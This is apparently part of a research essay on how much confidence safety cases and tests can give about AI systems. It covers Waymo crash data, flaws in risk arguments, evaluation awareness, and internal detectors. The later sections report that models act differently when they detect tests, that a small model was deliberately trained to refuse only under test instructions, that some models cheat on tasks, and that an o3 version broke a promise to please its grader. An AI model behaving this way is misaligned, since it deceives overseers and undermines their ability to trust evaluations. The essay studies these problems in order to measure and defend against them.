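### What Waymo's miles can support

Driverless cars are a recent example of an AI system that earned confidence through use. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that its cars had since driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% according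 to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance has little effect on the estimated reduction. If the human figure is exact and the crashes are independent, the 95% range is roughly 79% to 84%. The larger uncertainty is probably whether the human figure reflects similar roads and conditions.

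An independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million autonomous miles. The 68% and 82% figures come from different data, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. Both support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate.

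The same mileage supports much less confidence about rarer harms. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an even larger reduction for serious crashes, but that estimate rests on fewer events. Even if there had been no deaths in 271 million miles, we could say with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for American drivers. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one death in ten billion miles. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence from mileage alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death, about 110 times what Waymo had driven.

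Software updates add another difficulty, because today's cars don't run exactly the same program as those that drove the earlier miles. Zhao and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to such changes, but the assessor still needs reason to believe the new version is at least nearly as safe as the old one.

### When one failure is irreversible

Waymo got its evidence by allowing crashes to happen. Each injury was serious for the people involved, but the company could investigate it and change its software. If an AI failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it in this way.

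This difference limits what anyone can safely learn from exposure. Suppose a safe system never causes a catastrophe, whereas a dangerous one has a probability $s$ of getting through a trial without causing one. If the trial ends without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is $1/s$. An assessor who starts at even odds needs a ratio of 19 to reach 95% confidence, so $s$ must be 1/19. A dangerous system would then have about a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe during the trial. Since the assessor gave the system an even chance of being dangerous, the total risk of a catastrophe during the trial is about 47%.

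Higher initial confidence makes the trial less dangerous, but the risk of catastrophe during the trial is still roughly equal to the doubt that a successful trial removes. An assessor who is already 99% confident and wants to reach 99.9% has to accept about a 0.9% risk of catastrophe. An uneventful record is therefore valuable to people who inherit it, but obtaining one is a poor justification for running the trial.

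Developers can avoid this trade if they can test the system where the same failure would do no lasting harm, such as in a simulation. They then need reason to believe the system behaves the same way outside the test, which is harder to establish if the system can recognise tests. They might also learn from smaller failures, as Waymo can from minor collisions, if those failures help predict larger ones.

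Developers can also release the system in stages. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a method called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which assessors make conservative predictions only for a limited period ahead and extend deployment as the record of safe operation grows. For cars, this keeps the number of people at risk small while confidence is low. It protects people much less if a single copy of the system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because even the smallest stage would expose everyone to that risk.

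## How errors in the safety argument limit confidence

If a single failure could be irreversible, developers cannot find out how safe a system is just by running it, so they have to rely more on reasoning. They might argue that the system lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would stop it from using one. That reasoning may contain a mistake, which limits how confident anyone can be in the conclusion, even if the estimated risk is almost zero.

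### A tiny estimate and an ordinary chance of error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall probability also has to allow for a flaw:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

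Suppose an argument concludes that the risk is one in a million. It has a 1% chance of being flawed, and harm is 10% likely if it is. Then

$$10^{-6}\times 0.99 + 0.1\times 0.01 \approx 0.001$$

The overall risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would barely change the overall risk.

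When the estimated risk is already close to zero, allowing for flaws in the safety argument raises the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower.

Some critics worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply does not apply to a technology if people can describe how it might cause a disaster.

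### How often arguments fail

To use the formula, an assessor needs to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, because the flaw is minor or nobody notices it.

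People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Ord and colleagues think a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

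An argument can also fail when the arithmetic is right. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted four to eight million. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the underlying theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

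The evidence makes it hard to believe that a complicated argument has only a one in a million chance of a serious flaw. But none of these figures is the error rate of safety arguments. A rounding error often doesn't change the conclusion, and people who assess catastrophic risks probably check their work more carefully than most.

### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter. One analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

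The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only observe a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Both factors in the second term matter, and here the chance of harm given the flaw turned out to be tiny.

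The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar worry about black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments in sequence. They argued first that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the collider would then be no more dangerous than cosmic rays. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

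Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the earlier ones fail, but they thought more work was necessary. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low.

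The physicists did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below $10^{-36}$. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence that the argument was sound, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the argument was flawed and the chance of disaster was 0.15%.

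### Seven components at 99.3%

AI safety cases contain many steps, and the argument could fail at any of them. Barrett and colleagues examined how these doubts add up, using a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for reasons it might fail. They may then give each part a probability and calculate their confidence in the conclusion.

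Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five days, and shutting the system down within one day. Each of the three claims had its own supporting condition, and a seventh component was the claim that these three claims were enough to establish the conclusion.

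If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the confidences in the components, there are two ways to calculate the overall confidence $c$. The *product* method multiplies them, and the *sum-of-doubts* method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one:

$$c = p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n \qquad\qquad c \ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The product is correct if the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts gives a minimum confidence that holds however the components are related.

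For 95% overall confidence, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components if all are equal. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven components are only a fragment of a full safety case. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95%. The requirement is far stricter if the harm could be extinction. Reaching 99.9999% overall with the sum of doubts would require each of the seven to have at most a one in seven million chance of being wrong.

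Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation has limits. Detection, updating and shutdown may depend on the same staff and budget, so they may not be fully independent. Dividing an argument into more steps also lowers the calculated confidence, even if the extra steps make the argument more thorough. Most importantly, the result applies only to arguments in which every component has to be true. Other structures, such as several different arguments for one claim, might support higher confidence.

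Bloomfield and Rushby have since come to a similar view. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low confidence in large arguments almost regardless of how the claims fit together. The structure makes an enormous difference. Here are their results for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

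| How the claims support the conclusion | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All three are necessary, and their relationship is unknown | At least 55% |
| All three are necessary and independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Each covers the whole problem, and their weaknesses overlap completely | 90% |
| Each covers the whole problem, and their weaknesses are independent | 99.7% |

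This doesn't help with Barrett and colleagues' example. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked it and found that the product was exactly right for the three main claims, because each stage depends on the success of the one before. A developer therefore can't avoid the 99.3% requirement just by choosing a different formula, and would need a different argument.

### Separate lines of argument

The last row of the table shows why engineers like more than one line of argument. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program is free of some fault, and an analysis of its code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the 5% and 10% doubts multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. Bishop and colleagues note that in the 1990s a British defence standard recommended arguments with two such "legs" but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second adds.

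However, it is hard to justify assuming that separate arguments are independent. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if they were independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Separate arguments may share errors, as separately written programs do, because the people who wrote them started from the same mistaken idea.

In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright studied this problem in an argument that combined testing with formal proof, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby adapt the network to show how a faulty specification can make test results misleading. Programmers write the software from the specification, and testers use the same specification to decide which outputs are correct. If it is wrong, the software may do the wrong thing and still pass. A proof that the software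 meets the specification would not reveal the problem either.

In an example that Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with invented numbers, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. A correct program passes the tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about three. If the assessors first confirm that the specification is suitable for testing, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5. The strength of real test evidence also depends on whether the specification is suitable for testing.

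If every argument for safety relies on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 1% chance of being false, confidence cannot exceed 99%, no matter how many arguments there are. The assumption might be, for example, that an AI model shows its full abilities when people test it. Raising the limit requires an argument that would still work if the assumption were false, like the one Giddings and Mangano found for black holes.

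### Searching for defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason why an argument might fail. Suppose a company's emergency shutdown procedure works in a test. Evidence that managers might ignore it under commercial pressure would be a defeater, because the test would no longer show what happens in a real emergency. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors record each defeater and how they dealt with it. Until they resolve it, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one.

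The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they are badly placed to find its weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving that job to challengers, first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence each correct for the other's bias. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

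A thorough search for flaws lowers the chance that the argument has one, but by an amount that is difficult to measure. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. Reviewers can also find only the flaws that somebody thinks of, and experts missed the problem with the cosmic ray argument for years.

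Nobody can test an advanced AI system for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has imagined, so the safety case relies on detecting them after release. Detection may fail, and assessors then have to judge how much harm would result from attacks they cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand harm whatever its source.

### Conservative claims

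Another response is to gather evidence for a very strong claim and then rely on a weaker one. An engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands might conclude that it is safe to assume it fails less than once in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues noticed this kind of reasoning in discussions about the Sizewell B reactor and worked out when it is valid.

Let $y$ be the bound in the strong claim and $x$ the doubt about it. In the worst case, as in conservative Bayesian inference, the system always fails if the claim is false, so the chance of failure on the next demand is

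$$y(1-x)+x = x+y-xy$$

This is Ord and colleagues' formula, assuming that harm is certain if the argument is flawed. If $y$ is one in 100,000 and $x$ is 1%, the result is about 1%, ten times the engineer's supposedly cautious figure of one in 1,000. To justify that figure, the engineer would need just over 99.9% confidence in the strong claim.

Conservative claims work only when doubt about the argument is already small, or when other evidence shows that a false claim would not be disastrous. Ord and colleagues also point out that choosing pessimistic values for the quantities in a model gives no protection if the theory or the model is wrong.

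### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some safety engineers oppose calculating confidence in an argument at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques for NASA and found counterexamples to nine. One counterexample involved an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every listed hazard. When they reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

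Graydon and Holloway complained more broadly that the inventors of these techniques usually presented an example with a plausible answer, and rarely ran an experiment or compared their results with historical cases. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under Assurance 2.0 nobody would calculate a number for an argument with a hopeless premise, because it would already have failed the check for soundness. In the hazard list example, their method gives about 0.009%. These replies deal with the counterexamples but don't supply the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby make fairly modest claims for the numbers, recommending them as a supplement to logical review, for comparing arguments and finding weak points.

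The inputs are uncertain as well. Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely eight defeaters were by polling 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, over several rounds. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and varied little when they repeated the process. The method had done better than a public forecasting site on a selected set of questions. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

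Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. But before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers expressed serious concerns in words. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, so AI differs from such cases only in degree. When people can't avoid a decision, they have to either state rough probabilities or leave them implicit.

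If calculated confidence is meaningless, a developer cannot use a figure of 95% to show that a system is safe, nor can a sceptic use the 99.3% requirement to show that safety is unachievable. Ord and colleagues' point still holds, because it needs only a rough judgement that a serious flaw in the argument is far more likely than the harm the argument predicts.

### How AI safety cases depart from established practice

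Advocates of safety cases for AI often point out that other dangerous industries already use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that this is a good reason to use them for AI only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind those safety cases. They find that much of the work on AI keeps the name and the basic idea but departs from how those industries make safety cases.

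The biggest difference is timing. In established industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until its retirement. AI safety cases tend to focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where confidence in an aircraft comes from careful decisions throughout its design, not just from tests in which it didn't crash. They also object to writing separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

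Critics also fault how some safety arguments are constructed. In the cyber misuse template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattacks" rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is sufficient. Leaving out the reasoning makes it harder for reviewers to find flaws in it. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for what results when developers write a safety case only to confirm a decision they have already made.

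These criticisms give reasons to expect more flaws in AI safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues do not measure how many there are or how much their own approach would reduce them. They think the flaws can be corrected. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines already extend the process to an earlier stage by calling for safety documentation before a training run continues. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that many of the quantitative methods from other industries will work for frontier AI, so better practice may produce sounder arguments without a reliable number for $P(\text{flawed})$.

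### Reactors and AI

Safety arguments in any field can be flawed, not only those about AI. Bloomfield and Rushby cite International Atomic Energy Agency guidance on nuclear plant software for a formula equivalent to Ord and colleagues'. If the possibility of error alone ruled out adequate confidence, nobody could have adequate confidence in a nuclear reactor.

Reactor engineers have a better way to find out how reliable their arguments are. At Sizewell B, for example, later tests supported the failure rate that regulators had already accepted for the protection software. An industry that makes many such comparisons can learn how often its arguments fail and which kinds fail most often, though one success doesn't establish an error rate.

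Nobody has been able to check a safety argument for a superhuman AI system against how the system behaved, so assessors have to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed from loosely related evidence, such as retracted papers and hospital errors. Outside reviewers have found weak steps in developers' arguments about current models, but their objections don't show that the arguments failed in practice.

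People also disagree about how likely harm is if the safety argument is flawed. Those who expect superintelligence to be disastrous by default will think harm very likely, while those who expect it to be mostly harmless will not. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, a 50% chance of harm given a flaw adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall risk, but a 0.1% chance adds only 0.001 percentage points.

How much errors in the safety argument matter for the confidence thesis depends on the risk limit. If the limit is 1%, an argument with a 5% chance of being flawed could still be good enough, provided that a flaw would lead to harm no more than 10% of the time. If the limit is one in ten million, the product of those two probabilities must be below that, and current methods can't convincingly show this for a superhuman system. This supports the known-methods version of the thesis for very strict limits,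 but not the in-principle version, since better arguments and independent checks could reduce both probabilities.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an argument about a rare disaster correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. AI developers could start to build the missing record by publishing such predictions for their current models and counting how often they are wrong.

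## What can be inferred when a system can tell it is being tested

Comparing predictions with the behaviour of current models is useful only if the observed behaviour is typical. Drivers may slow down when they see a speed camera, so its readings may not show how fast they usually drive. Tests of AI have the same problem if a model shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

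Unlike undecidability, this problem directly affects confidence. Passing a test is normally evidence that a system is safe, because unsafe systems fail more often than safe ones. If unsafe systems pass just as often, a pass gives an assessor no reason to be more confident.

### Two models with the same test record

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this. Suppose that model $A$ is aligned and model $M$ has *concealed misalignment*: it has aims that its developers did not intend, but it behaves acceptably whenever people test it. The theorem has three conditions:

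- Assessors observe only behaviour, and only in a finite set of test situations.
- A model's behaviour can depend on signs that help to distinguish tests from ordinary use.
- $A$ and $M$ behave identically in every test situation but differently in some other situations.

The proof is short. The probability of any test record $D$ depends on what the evaluator does and how the model responds. The evaluator follows the same procedure with both models, and both models give each response with the same probability. Therefore

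$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid M)} = 1$$

A test result with a likelihood ratio of one leaves belief unchanged. An assessor who starts with a 20% probability that the system is $M$ and an 80% probability that it is $A$ still has those probabilities after a million such results.

Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility, and accepts that tests are good at finding failures. The result depends almost entirely on the condition that $A$ and $M$ behave identically in tests. We can imagine a version of any product that passes every test and fails somewhere else, such as a kettle that boils water perfectly in the laboratory and later explodes in use. People don't worry about such a kettle because we know of nothing that would produce one.

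Training rewards an AI model for behaving well in the situations that developers grade, and a model that can recognise those situations might learn to behave well only there. The theorem does not give the probability of this happening, so the assessor has to base their prior belief on other evidence.

Tests still help with misalignment that a model does not conceal. Suppose an assessor assigns an 80% probability to the model being aligned, 10% to it having misalignment that the tests would expose, and 10% to it having concealed misalignment. After a clean record, the total probability of misalignment falls from 20% to about 11%. More tests of the same kind cannot lower it further. The probability of *concealed* misalignment rises slightly, from 10% to about 11%, because the clean record rules out the misalignment that the tests would expose.

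### Blue guardrails and a small language model

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but appear only half the time in ordinary use. One version of the agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The second version responds only to the blue guardrails, so a model can be evaluation-aware in this sense without intending to deceive.

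He then built a language model with the same property by further training Llama-3.2-3B, a small, freely available model. It learned to print a label meaning "refuse" when the opening instruction announced a test, and a label meaning "comply" when it announced ordinary use. The labels stood in for real behaviour, so the experiment involved no harmful content. On new questions, the model printed the intended label every time under both instructions. A tester who used only the test instruction would have seen a model that always refuses.

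The result changed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. In 2,880 trials, half indicating a test and half indicating ordinary use, the model printed the intended label only 15.9% of the time. He interprets this as a different choice of behaviour in about 84% of cases, but his own breakdown does not support that, because the model printed neither label in two thirds of the trials. It refused 458 times and never complied when the instructions indicated a test, and refused 501 times and complied once when they indicated ordinary use. The model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test.

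The experiment shows that a model of this kind can be made with one ordinary graphics processor. It doesn't show how often normal training produces such a model, because this one was deliberately trained to behave this way. Rewording a sentence was enough to reveal that the model's behaviour depended on the instruction. A more capable model might respond to the meaning of the situation, which would be harder for testers to vary.

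### Evaluation awareness in current models

OpenAI finds that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses this evaluation awareness and whether results from fixed tests apply elsewhere. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

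A month earlier, OpenAI had published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which directly compared six models' success rates in safety tests with their success rates in similar situations in real use. The models were acting as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did *worse* in the tests.

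Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose made a large difference, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting performance in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

These tests therefore made the agents look less safe than they were in comparable real situations, whereas concealed misalignment would make them look safer. This is mildly reassuring about those six models. But the experiment shows that an agent's beliefs about a test's purpose can change the score. Another test might produce an error in the other direction, and an assessor who doesn't know the direction cannot correct for it.

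A smaller experiment found an effect in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they could cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the models that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

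A tester who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold. But the 34% comes from an artificial environment, so it is not the rate in ordinary use, and peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The result may also be compatible with the finding that announcing an evaluation makes no difference, because the added line hints at what the test measures as well as announcing it.

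Anthropic measures evaluation awareness partly from the inside. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit. Another model then scores how far awareness of being in a test shaped something the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts in which the score indicated a connection to a concrete choice:

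| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The blogger objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without an estimate, readers know the audit is less reliable but not how much to adjust its conclusions.

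The laboratory Neo Research found that Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

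Developers need not have intended any of this. OpenAI found that, as capabilities training went on, its model o3 and newer models reasoned more about things like how a task is set up and judged. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026) reports that during this training, o3 went from explicitly remarking that the task looked like an alignment test in 2% of cases in such tests to doing so in 20.6%. If this continues, alignment tests will become less informative as models become more capable, unless testers improve them too.

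### Making a test informative again

The theorem's conditions also suggest what testers could change. If a model has few signs by which to tell tests from ordinary use, it has little opportunity to behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on the difference. Let $I$ be the amount of information that the model's observations carry about which situation it is in, measured in natural units. Let $V$ be the largest possible difference between the two situations in the probability of any action. Then

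$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

For example, suppose tests and ordinary use are equally common, and tests are so realistic that the best possible guess about which is happening is right only 55% of the time. Then $I$ is about 0.005, and the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and ordinary use. This bound is useful for common misbehaviour such as cheating on programming tasks. But if the risk limit allows a catastrophic action only once in a million uses, the possible difference of 10 percentage points is 100,000 times the limit. For this bound alone to guarantee a difference below one in a million, $I$ would have to be below half a trillionth.

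One practical method is to replay real conversations with a new model before its release, while protecting users' privacy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes using this method on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. On measures of evaluation awareness, the simulation was also much closer to real use than traditional tests were.

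Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate, because a realistic test has to reproduce the files, networks and services they act on. The method is also limited to risks common enough to appear in current traffic, as OpenAI notes. Ordinary conversations give a model few chances to cause a catastrophe, so replaying them provides little evidence about what it would do given such a chance.

Testers can also create situations in which two models that otherwise behave alike should behave differently. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, did this with OpenAI, as 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes. One kind of model does what its developers want because it has adopted their intentions, and another because it expects the *grader*, the automated system that scores its answers, to reward it. Both behave the same way in normal training, so testers can't tell them apart by their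 behaviour there.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing tasks, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. A version of o3 from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

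Such a large difference is strong evidence that this version of o3 was trying to satisfy the grader. It had not yet received any safety training, so these are not the rates for the released model. The study shows that a test can separate two hypotheses that had a likelihood ratio of one under ordinary tests. But researchers have to think of the right contrast and manage to change what the model believes. A model with some other hidden aim might behave the same way in both copies.

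### Which claims behavioural tests can support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider what this means for regulation. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that many expect evidence about properties such as hidden objectives, which outside evaluators usually can't check because they see only a model's behaviour. They match types of claim to types of evidence as follows:

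| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness is within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model is not deceptive | Insufficient | Needed |

It is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that solves a hard chemistry problem has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have used it. Seth and Sankarapu therefore include the claim that a model's dangerous capabilities are *limited* among those that behavioural tests cannot verify.

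The table's first row is more permissive than the theorem allows. A model could be fair or robust only when it detects a test, like the agent that was safe only near blue guardrails. Seth and Sankarapu restrict their argument to claims with severe consequences, and they think behavioural evidence is often adequate for claims with moderate ones. That is reasonable if people can notice and correct errors after release, but it is a judgement about stakes, since the tests have the same limits for both kinds of claim.

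Whether a clean record is sufficient depends on the risk limit and the required confidence, and one that falls short of a strict standard is still evidence. Even if methods for understanding a model's internals are needed, they may not be enough. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think the methods are not yet mature enough to verify these claims alone.

### What an internal detector adds

Evidence from inside a model can help because the theorem covers only observed behaviour. Two models can give the same answers while their internal computations differ. Researchers can look for such differences with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property from the numbers a network computes internally. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

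Suppose, then, that a detector raises an alarm for 95% of misaligned models and for 1% of aligned ones. An assessor starts with a 20% probability that the model is misaligned, and behavioural tests leave that figure unchanged. If the detector is independent of those tests and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of alignment is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.05} = 19.8$$

and the remaining probability of misalignment is

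$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 1.2\%$$

A single clean result from this detector therefore lowers the probability of misalignment more than any number of uninformative tests. To lower it to 0.1%, the assessor needs a total ratio of about 250. A single detector with the same false-alarm rate could provide that ratio only if it missed at most about 0.4% of misaligned models.

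| Evidence, all clean | Likelihood ratio | Remaining probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that both kinds of model always pass | 1 | 20% |
| One detector that misses 5% | 19.8 | 1.2% |
| The same, plus a second that catches half of what the first misses | about 39 | 0.6% |
| Two such detectors with independent errors | about 390 | 0.06% |

The last two rows differ tenfold because detectors can share blind spots, just as separate safety arguments can share errors. Eliminating false alarms would raise the ratio for one detector only from 19.8 to 20, because the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends mainly on how many misaligned models the detector misses.

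The answer also depends heavily on the probability the assessor started with. After the same clean result from one detector, an assessor who started at 5% would be left with about 0.3%, and one who started at 50% with nearly 5%. Two reasonable people could therefore agree completely about the detector and still disagree about whether the system meets a 1% limit.

### Whether the detector's error rates apply

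The example assumes that the 95% applies to misaligned models, but the probe figures describe deceptive responses. A model with a hidden aim might answer every test question honestly, leaving no deceptive response to detect. The assessor would need a way to detect the aim itself, or to detect that the model would act differently elsewhere. False alarms are also counted per response. At a rate of 1%, a probe would flag about ten of every 1,000 honest responses, so assessors would have to decide how many flags a clean result could include.

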